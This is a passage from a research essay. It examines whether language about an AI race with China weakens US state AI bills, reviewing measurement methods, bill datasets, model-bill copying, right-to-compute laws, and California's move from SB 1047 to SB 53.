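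It is sensible to fix the model and the prompt before looking at any results, and to have experts code a random sample of the collection. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends coding 5–10%, which would be 90 to 180 bills in a collection the size of Pham and colleagues'. Statistical packages described in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) use the expert sample to estimate the model's errors and adjust the final regression for them. Keeping the model's probabilities (60% race framing, for example) instead of only its final label also helps, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

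Baumann and colleagues found that these corrections brought false positives down to the normal rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false positives to around 10%. A researcher with a small budget might therefore do better to read 100 bills carefully than to run 1,800 through a model.

### Measuring stringency

Counting binding words is easy to do and to repeat, but the count can fall even when people's duties barely change. RegData, a dataset from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, counts "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited" as restrictions. By this measure, the restrictions of the National Labor Relations Board, a US federal agency, fell from 1,327 to 854 within two days in March 2017, although employers and unions had much the same duties as before. The center explained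 in *NLRB Change Shows Agencies Can Simplify Regulations* that the board had replaced "shall" with "will", "must" or "may", mostly in passages about the work of its own members and staff.

Counting the word "shall" can also overstate a rule's strength. Coglianese and colleagues (2021) studied what they call "unrules", the waivers, exemptions and exceptions that lift or narrow a duty. A sentence such as "this section shall not apply to developers with fewer than 500 employees" adds a "shall" to the total while exempting most firms.

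Listing the duties one by one is a better approach. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey did this by computer for 954 pairs of proposed and final federal rules. Only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognizable form. About 13,700 disappeared and 2,050 were modified, while fewer than 1% of the survivors switched between mandatory and permissive wording. A researcher who looks only for "must" turning into "may" will therefore miss most weakening, which happens by deletion. But Leahey's method treats a heavily rewritten duty as a deleted one, so a person should read the apparent deletions before counting them.

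Someone still has to judge how demanding each remaining duty is. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) offers useful rules for this. Evaluators score each item on a five-point scale from "absent" to "comprehensive" and must cite the provision behind each score. They rate how detailed a rule is separately from its legal force, since voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute. If they can't establish whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" instead of absent. They also fix the weights of the items before scoring, so they can't adjust them to suit a favored country. The framework is for whole national portfolios and still needs testing with several evaluators, but the rules would work equally well for a single bill.

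*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool that is closer to what a study of AI bills needs. The tool scores documents on 31 items in five areas. Within safety and security, testing has a weight of 25%, incident reporting 15% and third-party audits 10%. The team interviewed 24 experts and compared the items with 91 model policies, then tried the tool on 883 more documents. Its "Global Competitiveness" item covers policies such as leadership in technical standards and access to foreign markets, so a bill could score well on it without mentioning a race.

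The main version of the instrument cuts each bill into overlapping 200-word passages, measures how close each passage is in meaning to each item, and keeps the highest score. Carvão and colleagues say clearly that this measures whether a topic is present, not its legal force. A clause that exempts companies from audits could score about as high on audits as one that requires them. The scores also barely separate safety from national security. The 20 documents that the team had chosen as models of safety policy averaged 53.3 for safety and 54.7 for national security. That would make it hard to detect the shift from general safety duties to security duties that the changed coverage hypothesis predicts.

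Carvão and colleagues also had commercial language models score bills from 0 to 100, and the scores varied widely between models. Under the same prompt, Gemini 3 Pro scored the AI provisions of a US defense authorization act 71.3 on national security, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored them 38.75.

That prompt takes at most the first 35,000 characters of a bill, roughly 5,500 words. Truncating longer bills biases the scores, because findings usually come first and penalties near the end. A long findings clause about China pushes the penalties past the cut-off, so the bill scores high on framing and low on stringency whatever duties it imposes. Truncation would then create the association between framing and weaker rules that the researcher was looking for.

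### One invented bill, coded twice

Suppose a state senator introduces an AI safety bill of 4,000 words and a committee amends it to 3,000. Two coders score both versions on seven items, giving each item 0 to 2 points.

| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | As introduced | As amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Voluntary | A few large developers | Most developers and business users | 2 | 1 |
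| Testing | None | Company chooses the test | Law or regulator sets the test | 2 | 1 |
| Audit | None | Internal | Independent | 2 | 0 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | Within 30 days | Within 3 days | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty | None | Low fixed maximum | Rises with harm or revenue | 1 | 1 |
| Enforcer | None named | Existing office, no new money | Office with its own budget | 1 | 1 |
| Private lawsuit | Not allowed | Only for some violations | Anyone harmed may sue | 1 | 0 |
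| **Total** | | | | **11** | **5** |

Stringency falls by 6 points out of 14. The committee also added exemptions, so "shall" appears almost as often, 58 times instead of 60. Its rate per 1,000 words rises from 15 to about 19, so judging the bill by that rate would make it seem stricter.

The framing score can mislead in a similar way. The introduced version contains 14 words from the researcher's list, but 12 of them are "race" in a section on discrimination, and only two are race framing. The committee deletes that section and adds a findings clause, leaving nine listed words, all of them race framing. The raw rate falls from 3.5 to 3 per 1,000 words, while the checked rate, which counts only race framing, rises from 0.5 to 3. Part of this rise comes from the shorter text, since the two original terms alone would have gone from 0.5 to 0.67. Because deleting duties raises the framing score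 even when no framing is added, a careful study would also report the number of terms.

The total score can also mislead. A bill with full marks on everything except penalties would score 12, even though companies could ignore it without punishment. The scoring also treats the step from no audit to an internal audit as equal to the step from an internal audit to an independent one, which is doubtful. There should be separate subtotals for penalties and enforcement, for duties about security, and for duties about discrimination.

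### From two scores to an estimated effect

One bill can't show that the framing caused the cuts. With a few hundred pairs of versions, a researcher could estimate a regression:

Δ*S* = *a* + *b*Δ*F* + *c*L + *d*P + *e*R + error

Δ*S* is the change in stringency, and Δ*F* is the change in checked race terms per 1,000 words. *L* is spending on lobbying against the bill, in millions of dollars, *P* is party control of the legislature, and *R* is legal risk, for example whether the federal government had threatened the state with a lawsuit. The coefficient *b* estimates how much stringency changes with each extra race term per 1,000 words when the other factors stay the same.

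Suppose the estimates are *a* = −1, *b* = −0.8 and *c* = −1. The invented bill's framing rose by 2.5, and opponents spent $2 million. If we leave out party and legal risk for simplicity, the regression predicts a change of −1 + (−0.8 × 2.5) + (−1 × 2) = −5. The actual change was −6, so the error is −1.

The controls matter because lobbying is a confounder. If lobbying spending tends to be $0.8 million higher for each extra race term per 1,000 words, a regression without L would give *b* as −0.8 + (−1 × 0.8) = −1.6. Half of that apparent effect of framing would be due to lobbying. But if race framing works partly by helping lobbyists, holding lobbying constant removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Researchers also can't control for confounders that leave no record, such as a private call from a governor's office.

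A difference-in-differences design accounts for some of the unrecorded factors. The researcher picks a national event, measures how bills changed after it, and subtracts the change in a group of bills that the event affected less. The executive order of December 2025 is an obvious candidate for the event, and child safety bills could serve as the comparison group because the order's planned preemption law would spare child safety rules.

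| Average stringency (invented) | Before the order | After the order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI bills | 8.0 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| Child safety bills | 7.0 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| Difference | | | **−1.1** |

The −1.1 is the estimated effect only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers usually check whether the two groups changed in parallel in earlier sessions. The comparison group must also be largely unaffected by the event. The White House opposed Utah's House Bill 286 even though it included child protection plans, so the pressure probably affected some child safety bills too, which would make the estimate understate the effect.

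A deeper problem is that the order combined race framing with threats of litigation and a possible loss of broadband money, so −1.1 would be the effect of all three. The release of a strong Chinese model, such as DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, increases race talk without threatening any state with a lawsuit. But it is also real news about competition, so it can't be used to distinguish the lost ground hypothesis from the real competition one. An event that changed only the language would avoid both problems, but it is hard to think of one.

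### Reverse causation and missing bills

A sponsor may also add race language after weakening a bill. For example, a sponsor who drops the audit in March to win a vote might add a paragraph on American leadership in April to justify the change. Comparing only the first and last versions would make the paragraph look like the cause. Researchers can reduce this problem by dating every amendment and testing whether framing in one version predicts cuts in the next. Even that wouldn't prove the framing caused the cuts, since the sponsor may have decided on them before writing the paragraph.

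A study of enacted laws leaves out rejected bills, which made up 36 of the 43 legislative documents in Fábrega and colleagues' collection. This omission would bias the result if race framing defeats the strictest bills outright. For example, if six bills each start at 11 points, a campaign about China might stop three of them while the other three pass with 10. The enacted laws would show a loss of one point each. Counting the rejected bills as zero, because they impose no duties, would raise the average loss to six.

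Text analysis can score vetoed bills and bills that died in committee, but not a bill that a legislator decided not to file, perhaps after seeing what happened to a colleague's, because there is no text to score. To look for evidence of such unfiled bills, researchers can interview legislative staff or check whether fewer strict bills appear after a campaign.

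## What large collections of AI bills show

Researchers have classified thousands of American AI bills, most of them from state legislatures, but their totals differ because they count different things. The totals politicians quote are much larger than the number of bills with duties that race framing could weaken.

### How many bills bind AI companies

Langehennig and Roney (2026) assembled the largest of these collections for *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*. They searched about 1.45 million state bills with two tiers of keywords and found 3,124 that were clearly about AI, then checked the method against a National Conference of State Legislatures database. A language model labeled each bill as regulatory, promotional or procedural, and people validated the labels. About 1,930 bills (61.7%) were regulatory. One in four was purely procedural, only ordering a study, a report or a task force,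 which leaves roughly one in eight that promote AI.

The promotional share is surprisingly small given how often politicians talk about leading in AI. But the labels describe what a bill does, so a bill labeled regulatory can still open with a paragraph about beating China. The labels also don't separate strict bills from mild ones.

A study of 1,804 bills from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University had similar results. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) ran a topic model on bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 and grouped the 12 topics by hand into seven clusters. A bill could belong to more than one cluster. Synthetic content, such as deepfakes, was the largest cluster with 542 bills, followed by task forces with 531. Task force bills made up about 26% of the state bills, close to Langehennig and Roney's one in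 four, but about half of the 240 bills in Congress.

Bills that would require audits, impact assessments or notices fall mostly into a cluster called consumer protection and system regulation. This cluster has 319 of the collection's 1,804 bills (18%), so a study of weakened safety duties would have a few hundred relevant bills. Pham and colleagues analyzed only the latest version of each bill, so their data can't show whether a duty was removed from an earlier version. They also trimmed the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words to the passages around their AI keywords, keeping 23% of the text on average. That is reasonable for finding topics, but it could remove a findings clause about China that doesn't mention AI.

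Most AI bills never become law. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that the legislative tracking firm MultiState counted 1,136 AI-related state bills in 2025. States enacted 136 of them, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. Hayden also examined 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, or 12%, had rules specific to developers or deployers (those who put an AI system to use). Only 12 states had passed such a law. Deepfakes were the subject of 82 laws in 38 states.

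Hayden was answering David Sacks, who had complained that fifty states were going in fifty directions and cited about 1,200 pending bills. Hayden wants any federal law to leave states free to protect children more strongly, and a low count suits that position. The count also depends on which laws it includes. The same memo lists 69 consumer protection laws in 28 states, although some restrict only government agencies and others confirm that existing law applies to AI.

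Even by a generous count, few enacted laws are available for a statistical study. With 33 laws, a correlation between framing and stringency would have to be about 0.34 or stronger to reach the usual threshold of significance, even without controlling for party, lobbying or legal risk. Including failed bills would enlarge the sample and reduce the selection problem.

Some laws also combine duties with help for industry. Hayden counts 20 economic development laws in 14 states. Alongside these, Hayden discusses two laws, in Utah and Texas, that regulate AI but give companies a defense against liability if they fix a violation or meet the law's governance requirements. Under Langehennig and Roney's scheme, each of these laws would have to go under a single heading.

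Bills about public administration seem to pass more easily than bills that bind companies. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, followed 386 bills from 2025 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. By October 20, states had passed 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance (38.6%), which mostly concerned the structure and operations of government. The rate was 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust, and lower for bills protecting individuals. About four-fifths of the transparency bills were still active, so their final rate may be higher.

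The lost ground and decoration hypotheses both predict this gap, because legislators would hesitate to impose binding rules on companies whether they feared losing a race or listened to donors. Denford and colleagues suspect instead that the gap exists because hardly anyone objects to good administration.

### Party and other confounders

Party is the best-documented influence on votes about AI. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 32 final votes from a set of 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states had enacted 27. Two coders classified a bill as consumer protection if it mentioned equal opportunity or protecting the public from misuse of AI or from discrimination. They put all other bills, many of which were meant to promote economic growth, in a second group.

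Parinandi and colleagues found that Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes on consumer protection bills, after controlling for ideology, economic conditions and several other factors. The predicted probability of a yes vote was 99.8% for Democrats and 84% for Republicans. So most Republicans supported these bills, though bills that reach a final vote usually pass. The study found no clear party difference on the remaining bills. It also found that AI votes became more partisan over the period, and faster than votes on other subjects.

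Party would be a confounder if Republicans also talked more about China, but Parinandi and colleagues didn't measure that. They classified bills by the language in each bill's summary or introduction, which is closer to measuring framing than stringency. A bill described as protecting consumers would count as consumer protection even if it required almost nothing.

The economy is another possible confounder. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators worried about appearing to promote a technology that destroys jobs. Hard times could also make legislators talk more about investment and growth, so competitiveness language would correlate with a lack of regulation even if neither caused the other.

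The evidence on industry influence is harder to interpret. Denford and colleagues looked for combinations of state characteristics that were associated with bills passing or failing. Bills tended not to pass in rich, Democratic-leaning states, and the researchers speculate that powerful technology companies there persuade legislators to stall. But the strongest pattern among states where bills did not pass was a weak business environment, and states with stronger business conditions had fewer failed bills. Lobbying was not among the six characteristics they compared, so the speculation remains untested.

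### Counts of competitive language

The best-known count of race framing covers news and commentary. For *Mainframes*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition. The articles came from the news agency Reuters, the military news site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. The number of articles that used the competition frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

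The number rose while the share fell because writing about AI was growing even faster. For example, 60 articles out of 600 is a smaller share than 10 out of 50. The early peak is more surprising because it came two years before China published its national AI plan. However, CSET's definition included rivalry between companies and a "battle for talent", so the 2015 figure may have had little to do with China.

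CSET also recorded why writers used the frame. Most used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to argue for a change or to criticize the frame itself. In the United States, the people who used it to argue for change came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. That fits the later argument, in which companies and senators have been prominent. But the count covers three outlets and no legislatures, and it ends before most of the state bills.

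In a newer study, *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Legislatures and governors set up these committees to study AI and recommend policy, so language from the national debate could enter state law early through their reports. Eleven of the 18 gave economic growth or competitiveness as a reason for the committee's work. Arkansas, for example, wanted to remain "at the forefront of AI innovation". Fifteen cited responsible governance, and many gave both reasons.

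Migineishvili and colleagues then scored how deeply each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, from 0 for no mention to 2 for a substantial discussion. The reports gave more attention to benefits. In government services, for example, they earned 30 of 36 possible points for benefits and 21 for risks. In health the figures were 23 and 17, and no report mentioned a risk in agriculture. The overall difference was highly significant. An interest in competitiveness could explain the gap, but a committee asked how a state might use AI will probably write more about uses than dangers anyway.

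The reports offer little support for the changed coverage hypothesis, which holds that competitive framing directs attention towards weapons and security. Only 13% of the reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research literature on AI risks. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of the reports. State committees that care about growth may not think of AI as a national security issue. If so, competitiveness language and race framing would have different effects on which risks a law covers.

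Outside the United States, researchers have mostly used topic models to track subjects, without measuring race framing. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) applied a topic model to eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025. The model sorted the documents' sentences into 227 clusters. About 14% of the clusters were too incoherent to interpret, and two experts identified 100 themes in the rest.

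Four documents from before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 dealt mainly with ethics, data governance and risks to vulnerable groups. Four later ones dealt mainly with enforcement, documentation and the duties of different companies, and gave less attention to AI's effects on the environment and on work. Much of the shift towards enforcement comes from comparing advice with law, because the earlier documents were non-binding advice from an expert group, while the later ones were the act itself, two sets of official guidelines and a code of practice. The shift is therefore not clear evidence that the EU became stricter during a supposed global race.

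The same problem would arise in China, where promotion and regulation are often in separate documents. Prabhakar and colleagues list 2022 rules on synthetic media and 2023 rules on generative AI, which impose duties on providers concerning training data, security assessments and content. The State Council's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is a plan to spread AI through the economy. A researcher who scored each document separately would find that the documents with the most language about growth imposed the fewest duties, even if officials had planned the two kinds together. American budget laws and safety laws could produce the same false pattern, so any study of a mixed collection should compare documents of the same type.

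### Copied bills

A copied bill may bring its justification with it. Text reuse detection looks for copying by comparing sentences. Pham and colleagues split each bill into sentences, discarded those shorter than ten words, and compared the rest with sentences from three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. In its basic form, the similarity of two sentences is

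similarity = 1 − (characters deleted + characters inserted) / (combined length of both sentences)

The version Pham and colleagues used also compares a short sentence with the most similar part of a longer one. They called a bill highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences reached 80% similarity.

Text reuse can show where a bill came from, but a person still has to check whether its duties survived. Suppose a template contains the sentence "A deployer shall conduct an annual impact assessment for each covered system", and a legislator changes "shall" to "may". The change takes four deletions and two insertions, and the two sentences total 150 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 6/150, or 96%. The program correctly identifies the sentence as copied, but the assessment is now optional.

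One template came from Workday, whose products rules on automated hiring can affect. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law is an advocacy group, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) writes model laws for state legislators. Pham and colleagues found these numbers of highly similar bills:

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress, Illinois, New York, Massachusetts, Washington |
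| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois, California, New York, Washington, Oklahoma, Rhode Island |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

The total for Workday is nine bills, two more than reporters and researchers had linked to it by name. Connecticut's SB 2, one of the six bills in the original press investigation, fell below the threshold. Pham and colleagues suggest that news coverage and opposition in 2024 may have contributed to the later decline.

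The Lawyers' Committee template spread furthest in Congress. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows it almost sentence by sentence but omits its section on data security. The ACLU, which helped produce the study, had endorsed that bill. Advocates of stricter rules evidently use templates too, so copying alone doesn't show whether a bill favors stricter or looser rules.

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4%, closely resembled any of the three templates. This count does not include all copying between states, such as New York's borrowing from California. Still, the low figure makes it unlikely that these three groups wrote the reasons most legislators give for their AI bills.

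Companies continue to supply text for AI bills. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported in September that technology companies were trying to write state chatbot safety rules to exempt some of their key products. If an exemption in a law matches a company's draft word for word, lobbying explains it better than race framing does, even if the law's findings clause mentions China. Researchers can make that comparison only if they obtain the draft, and companies have little reason to publish one.

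### Right-to-compute laws

Montana passed a law in 2025 that limits future regulation. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) covers government actions that restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources and so infringe rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts use much the same words for their strictest constitutional test.

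The Montana Legislature justifies its *Right to Compute Act* partly by complaining that governments "increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions" on computing, some of which may infringe constitutional rights. It also acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computers may pose a high risk to public health and safety. These arguments about liberty and danger don't depend on China having an AI industry.

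The campaign to spread the law does use competitive language. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* told legislators that the state had "a golden opportunity to lead the nation" by becoming the second to pass one. This contest is between American states, and a state wins by being first to limit regulation. The China argument comes from an outside observer, the bill-tracking firm MultiState. Its *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) connected that year's slowdown in state AI regulation with fear of geopolitical competition after the excitement over the Chinese company DeepSeek. MultiState follows state bills closely, but it offered this judgment as commentary and had not measured the effect.

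ALEC adopted its model Right to Compute Act on August 11, 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, several months after Montana enacted its own law. R Street's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls the template "essentially identical" to Montana's law. ALEC's *Communications and Technology* presents New Hampshire's HB 1124 as building on the template's principles and says the bill would shift the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. A text reuse program would easily find the match between Montana's law and ALEC's template, but a researcher who ignored the dates would wrongly conclude that Montana copied ALEC.

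Legislators in Ohio and South Dakota have also considered similar bills, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. Such proposals can fail even with Republican sponsors. On January 7, 2026, New Hampshire's House rejected by voice vote a separate proposal to put the right into the state constitution, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

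Right-to-compute laws are hard to score for stringency. The James Madison Institute notes that Montana's framework pairs the right with risk management for AI in critical infrastructure, so someone scoring the act would give it some points for a safety duty. But its larger effect may be to discourage future rules. An agency that wanted to require testing might have to prove in court that no weaker requirement would be enough, and its lawyers might advise against trying. The failed constitutional amendment in New Hampshire would have mattered more, partly because a later legislature can override an ordinary statute like Montana's.

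### Whether arguments spread with laws

ALEC's template shows that a law's operative text can spread between states. The best evidence on whether the arguments for a law also spread concerns smoking. Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest (2021), in *Policy Diffusion: The Issue-Definition Stage*, applied topic models to more than 52,000 newspaper paragraphs about smoking restrictions in 49 American states between 1996 and 2013. They tested whether adoption of the restrictions in other states predicted how newspapers later discussed them. Earlier adoptions predicted the use of frames about practical consequences but made no detectable difference to frames about whether restrictions were justified in principle.

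Race framing contains both kinds of argument. The claim that a testing rule will drive developers to another state is practical, and legislators could learn from what happened in other states. The claim that America must not lose to China is closer to an argument from principle. If AI resembles smoking, the practical claim should spread as states adopt laws, while talk of China should depend more on national politics. This prediction still needs testing, because the smoking evidence comes from newspapers rather than the findings clauses of bills, and smoking bans involved no foreign rival.

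There is little evidence on AI laws themselves. Parinandi and colleagues found no significant tendency for states to adopt AI laws after neighboring or politically similar states did, but there were so few laws by 2022 that they could hardly have detected such a tendency. In their main model, a neighbor's adoption could have done anything from cutting a state's odds of adopting an AI law by about 60% to multiplying them by 15. Langehennig and Roney's much larger collection could narrow that range.

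### Framing and stringency together

No known study scores the same AI bills for both race framing and stringency and tests whether the two are related. Migineishvili and colleagues have roughly similar measures of both for the 18 committee reports they studied, but they did not compare the risk scores of the 11 states that cited growth with those of the other seven. Anyone could make this comparison with their data, but such a small sample would reveal only a large difference, and committee reports impose no duties.

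Studies of Congress have a different gap. Carvão and colleagues describe a study in which Ha applied a topic model and a list of positive and negative words to summaries of 204 AI bills from 2021 to 2024. The summaries were 10 to 50 words long, which left almost no room for a findings clause or the details of a duty. Carvão and colleagues scored full texts for both global competitiveness and safety, but their scores show only that a topic is present.

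The quickest next step may be to combine existing data. Carvão and colleagues tested their instrument on 883 documents from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies that CSET maintains. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an MIT project that scored more than 1,000 documents from the same archive on how fully they cover each of 24 risks, using a scale of 1 to 3. Matching the two sets would show whether documents that discuss competitiveness cover fewer risks or different ones. A finding that they cover different risks would bear directly on the changed coverage hypothesis.

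Such a comparison would still not measure legal force, so someone would also have to score the duties by hand. The 319 bills in Pham and colleagues' consumer protection cluster would be a sensible place to start, because two coders could finish them in about two months at an hour per bill.

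## Versions of the same law compared

Researchers can't yet use large collections of bills to study framing and stringency together, but a few AI laws have changed publicly enough to compare their versions by hand. Comparing two versions of the same law holds the jurisdiction and subject constant, and often the sponsor too, which removes many of the differences between unrelated bills. The versions are also dated, so a researcher can check who was talking about China when a duty was removed.

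### California's two attempts

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both of California's bills on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 is a new bill, not an amended SB 1047, but the author, governor and controlling party were the same, so the comparison is unusually fair. The table draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators. The 72-hour deadline comes from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

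| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who handle safety risks | Kept |
| Safety plan | Protocol before training, with set safeguards and the ability to shut the model down | Published framework on listed topics; the company chooses its own standards | Weakened |
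| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Mostly weakened |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Power to update the law's scope | New state board | Department of Technology may only recommend changes | Weakened |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
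| Independent audit | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Report with each new model | No | Yes | Added |
| Regular summaries for the state of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Added |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, a first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. But the state could have imposed it only if the model had caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat. SB 53 allows a fine when a large company fails to publish a required document or follow its own framework, so the state may impose these smaller fines more often.

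Opponents of SB 1047 used both race framing and competitiveness language. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener in August that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to introduce new burdens. The letter then set out seven objections, on start-ups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague wording, the shutdown duty and open-source models, and none of their headings mentions China. The firm also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by interfering with interstate commerce, an objection that does not depend on competition from other countries.

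Transformer attributes the claim that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead" to a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for, but the line may not have been a campaign slogan. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) uses almost the same words in the reporter's summary of what opponents said. China comes last in that summary, after objections to vague language, liability for what customers do with a model, and harm to small developers.

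OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once in its letter against the bill, arguing that a federal framework would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". Most of the letter is about whether states or the federal government should act. OpenAI wanted federal agencies to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks because these concern national security, and it suggested that states work on issues like deepfakes and bias in hiring. This fits poorly with the changed coverage hypothesis, because a company used national security as a reason to take security duties away from a state.

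Other opponents focused on California's own competitive position. Chamber of Progress warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that other states would fill the void. Eight organizations, in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), urged California not to follow Europe and predicted that the bill would undercut the state's lead. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the bill's liability provisions, customer checks and shutdown requirement.

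### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom (2024) gave different reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He asked for rules based on evidence and accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

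The message contains competitiveness language but doesn't mention China. Newsom pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public. The word "race" appears once, in his remark that "we race to regulate" a young technology, which a simple word count would wrongly record as race framing. A count based on some press coverage would make the same error. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the requirements could burden California's companies "as Silicon Valley competes in the global AI race", a phrase Newsom did not use.

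Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. SB 53 lends this complaint some support. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations, and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Newsom's main worry had been that SB 1047 overlooked small developers, he would have had at least as much reason to veto SB 53. The newer bill met his request for evidence, since it followed a report from an expert group he had set up, and it provides for a yearly review of its scope. But the bills differ most in how much they require of companies, which suggests that the burden mattered more in 2024 than the message implies.

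Newsom was concerned about that burden before the August letters. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him warning at a May 2024 conference that over-regulation could put the state "in a perilous position". Lobbyists may have strengthened this view, but they probably didn't need to mention China to do so.

### California's findings and the final cuts

The findings clause in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has 16 parts. In the first, legislators declare that California "is leading the world" in AI innovation and research. The second lists benefits for medicine, wildfire prevention and the economy, and in a later one legislators say they want to avoid burdening smaller companies. The clause also includes warnings about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and a finding that voluntary reporting by companies isn't consistent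 enough to protect the public. None of the 16 parts mentions China, a foreign rival or a race.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) opened with nearly the same sentence about leading the world. Because that boast hardly changed between the two bills, it can't explain why the duties shrank considerably.

The strongest language came from the California Governor's Office when the safety duties became law. Its press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), has a section headed "California's AI dominance" and compares the state's share of American AI job postings, 15.7%, with those of Texas and New York. Newsom presented safety rules as part of winning a contest between states.

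SB 53's last weeks in the legislature provide better evidence about causes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had become narrower since the committee first passed it, and said the purpose was "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also connects the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

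Two of these cuts went against the advice of Newsom's own experts, who had stressed independent evaluation and cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. The group was not hostile to industry, as one of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024).

The higher revenue threshold addresses a concrete objection that Andreessen Horowitz raised in 2024. The firm argued that a threshold fixed in computing operations would soon cover start-ups, because the computing used to train leading models was growing about fourfold each year. Under SB 53, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue avoids the main duties however much computing it uses. Legislators could accept the firm's argument without holding any view about China.

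In the debate over SB 53, China came up as an argument for covering more companies. Three trade groups, including the state chamber of commerce, cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful and possibly dangerous models. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, though they may mainly have wanted to spread the burden beyond the biggest firms. The revenue threshold stayed, and so did the 15-day deadline for incident reports, which the groups thought too rigid.

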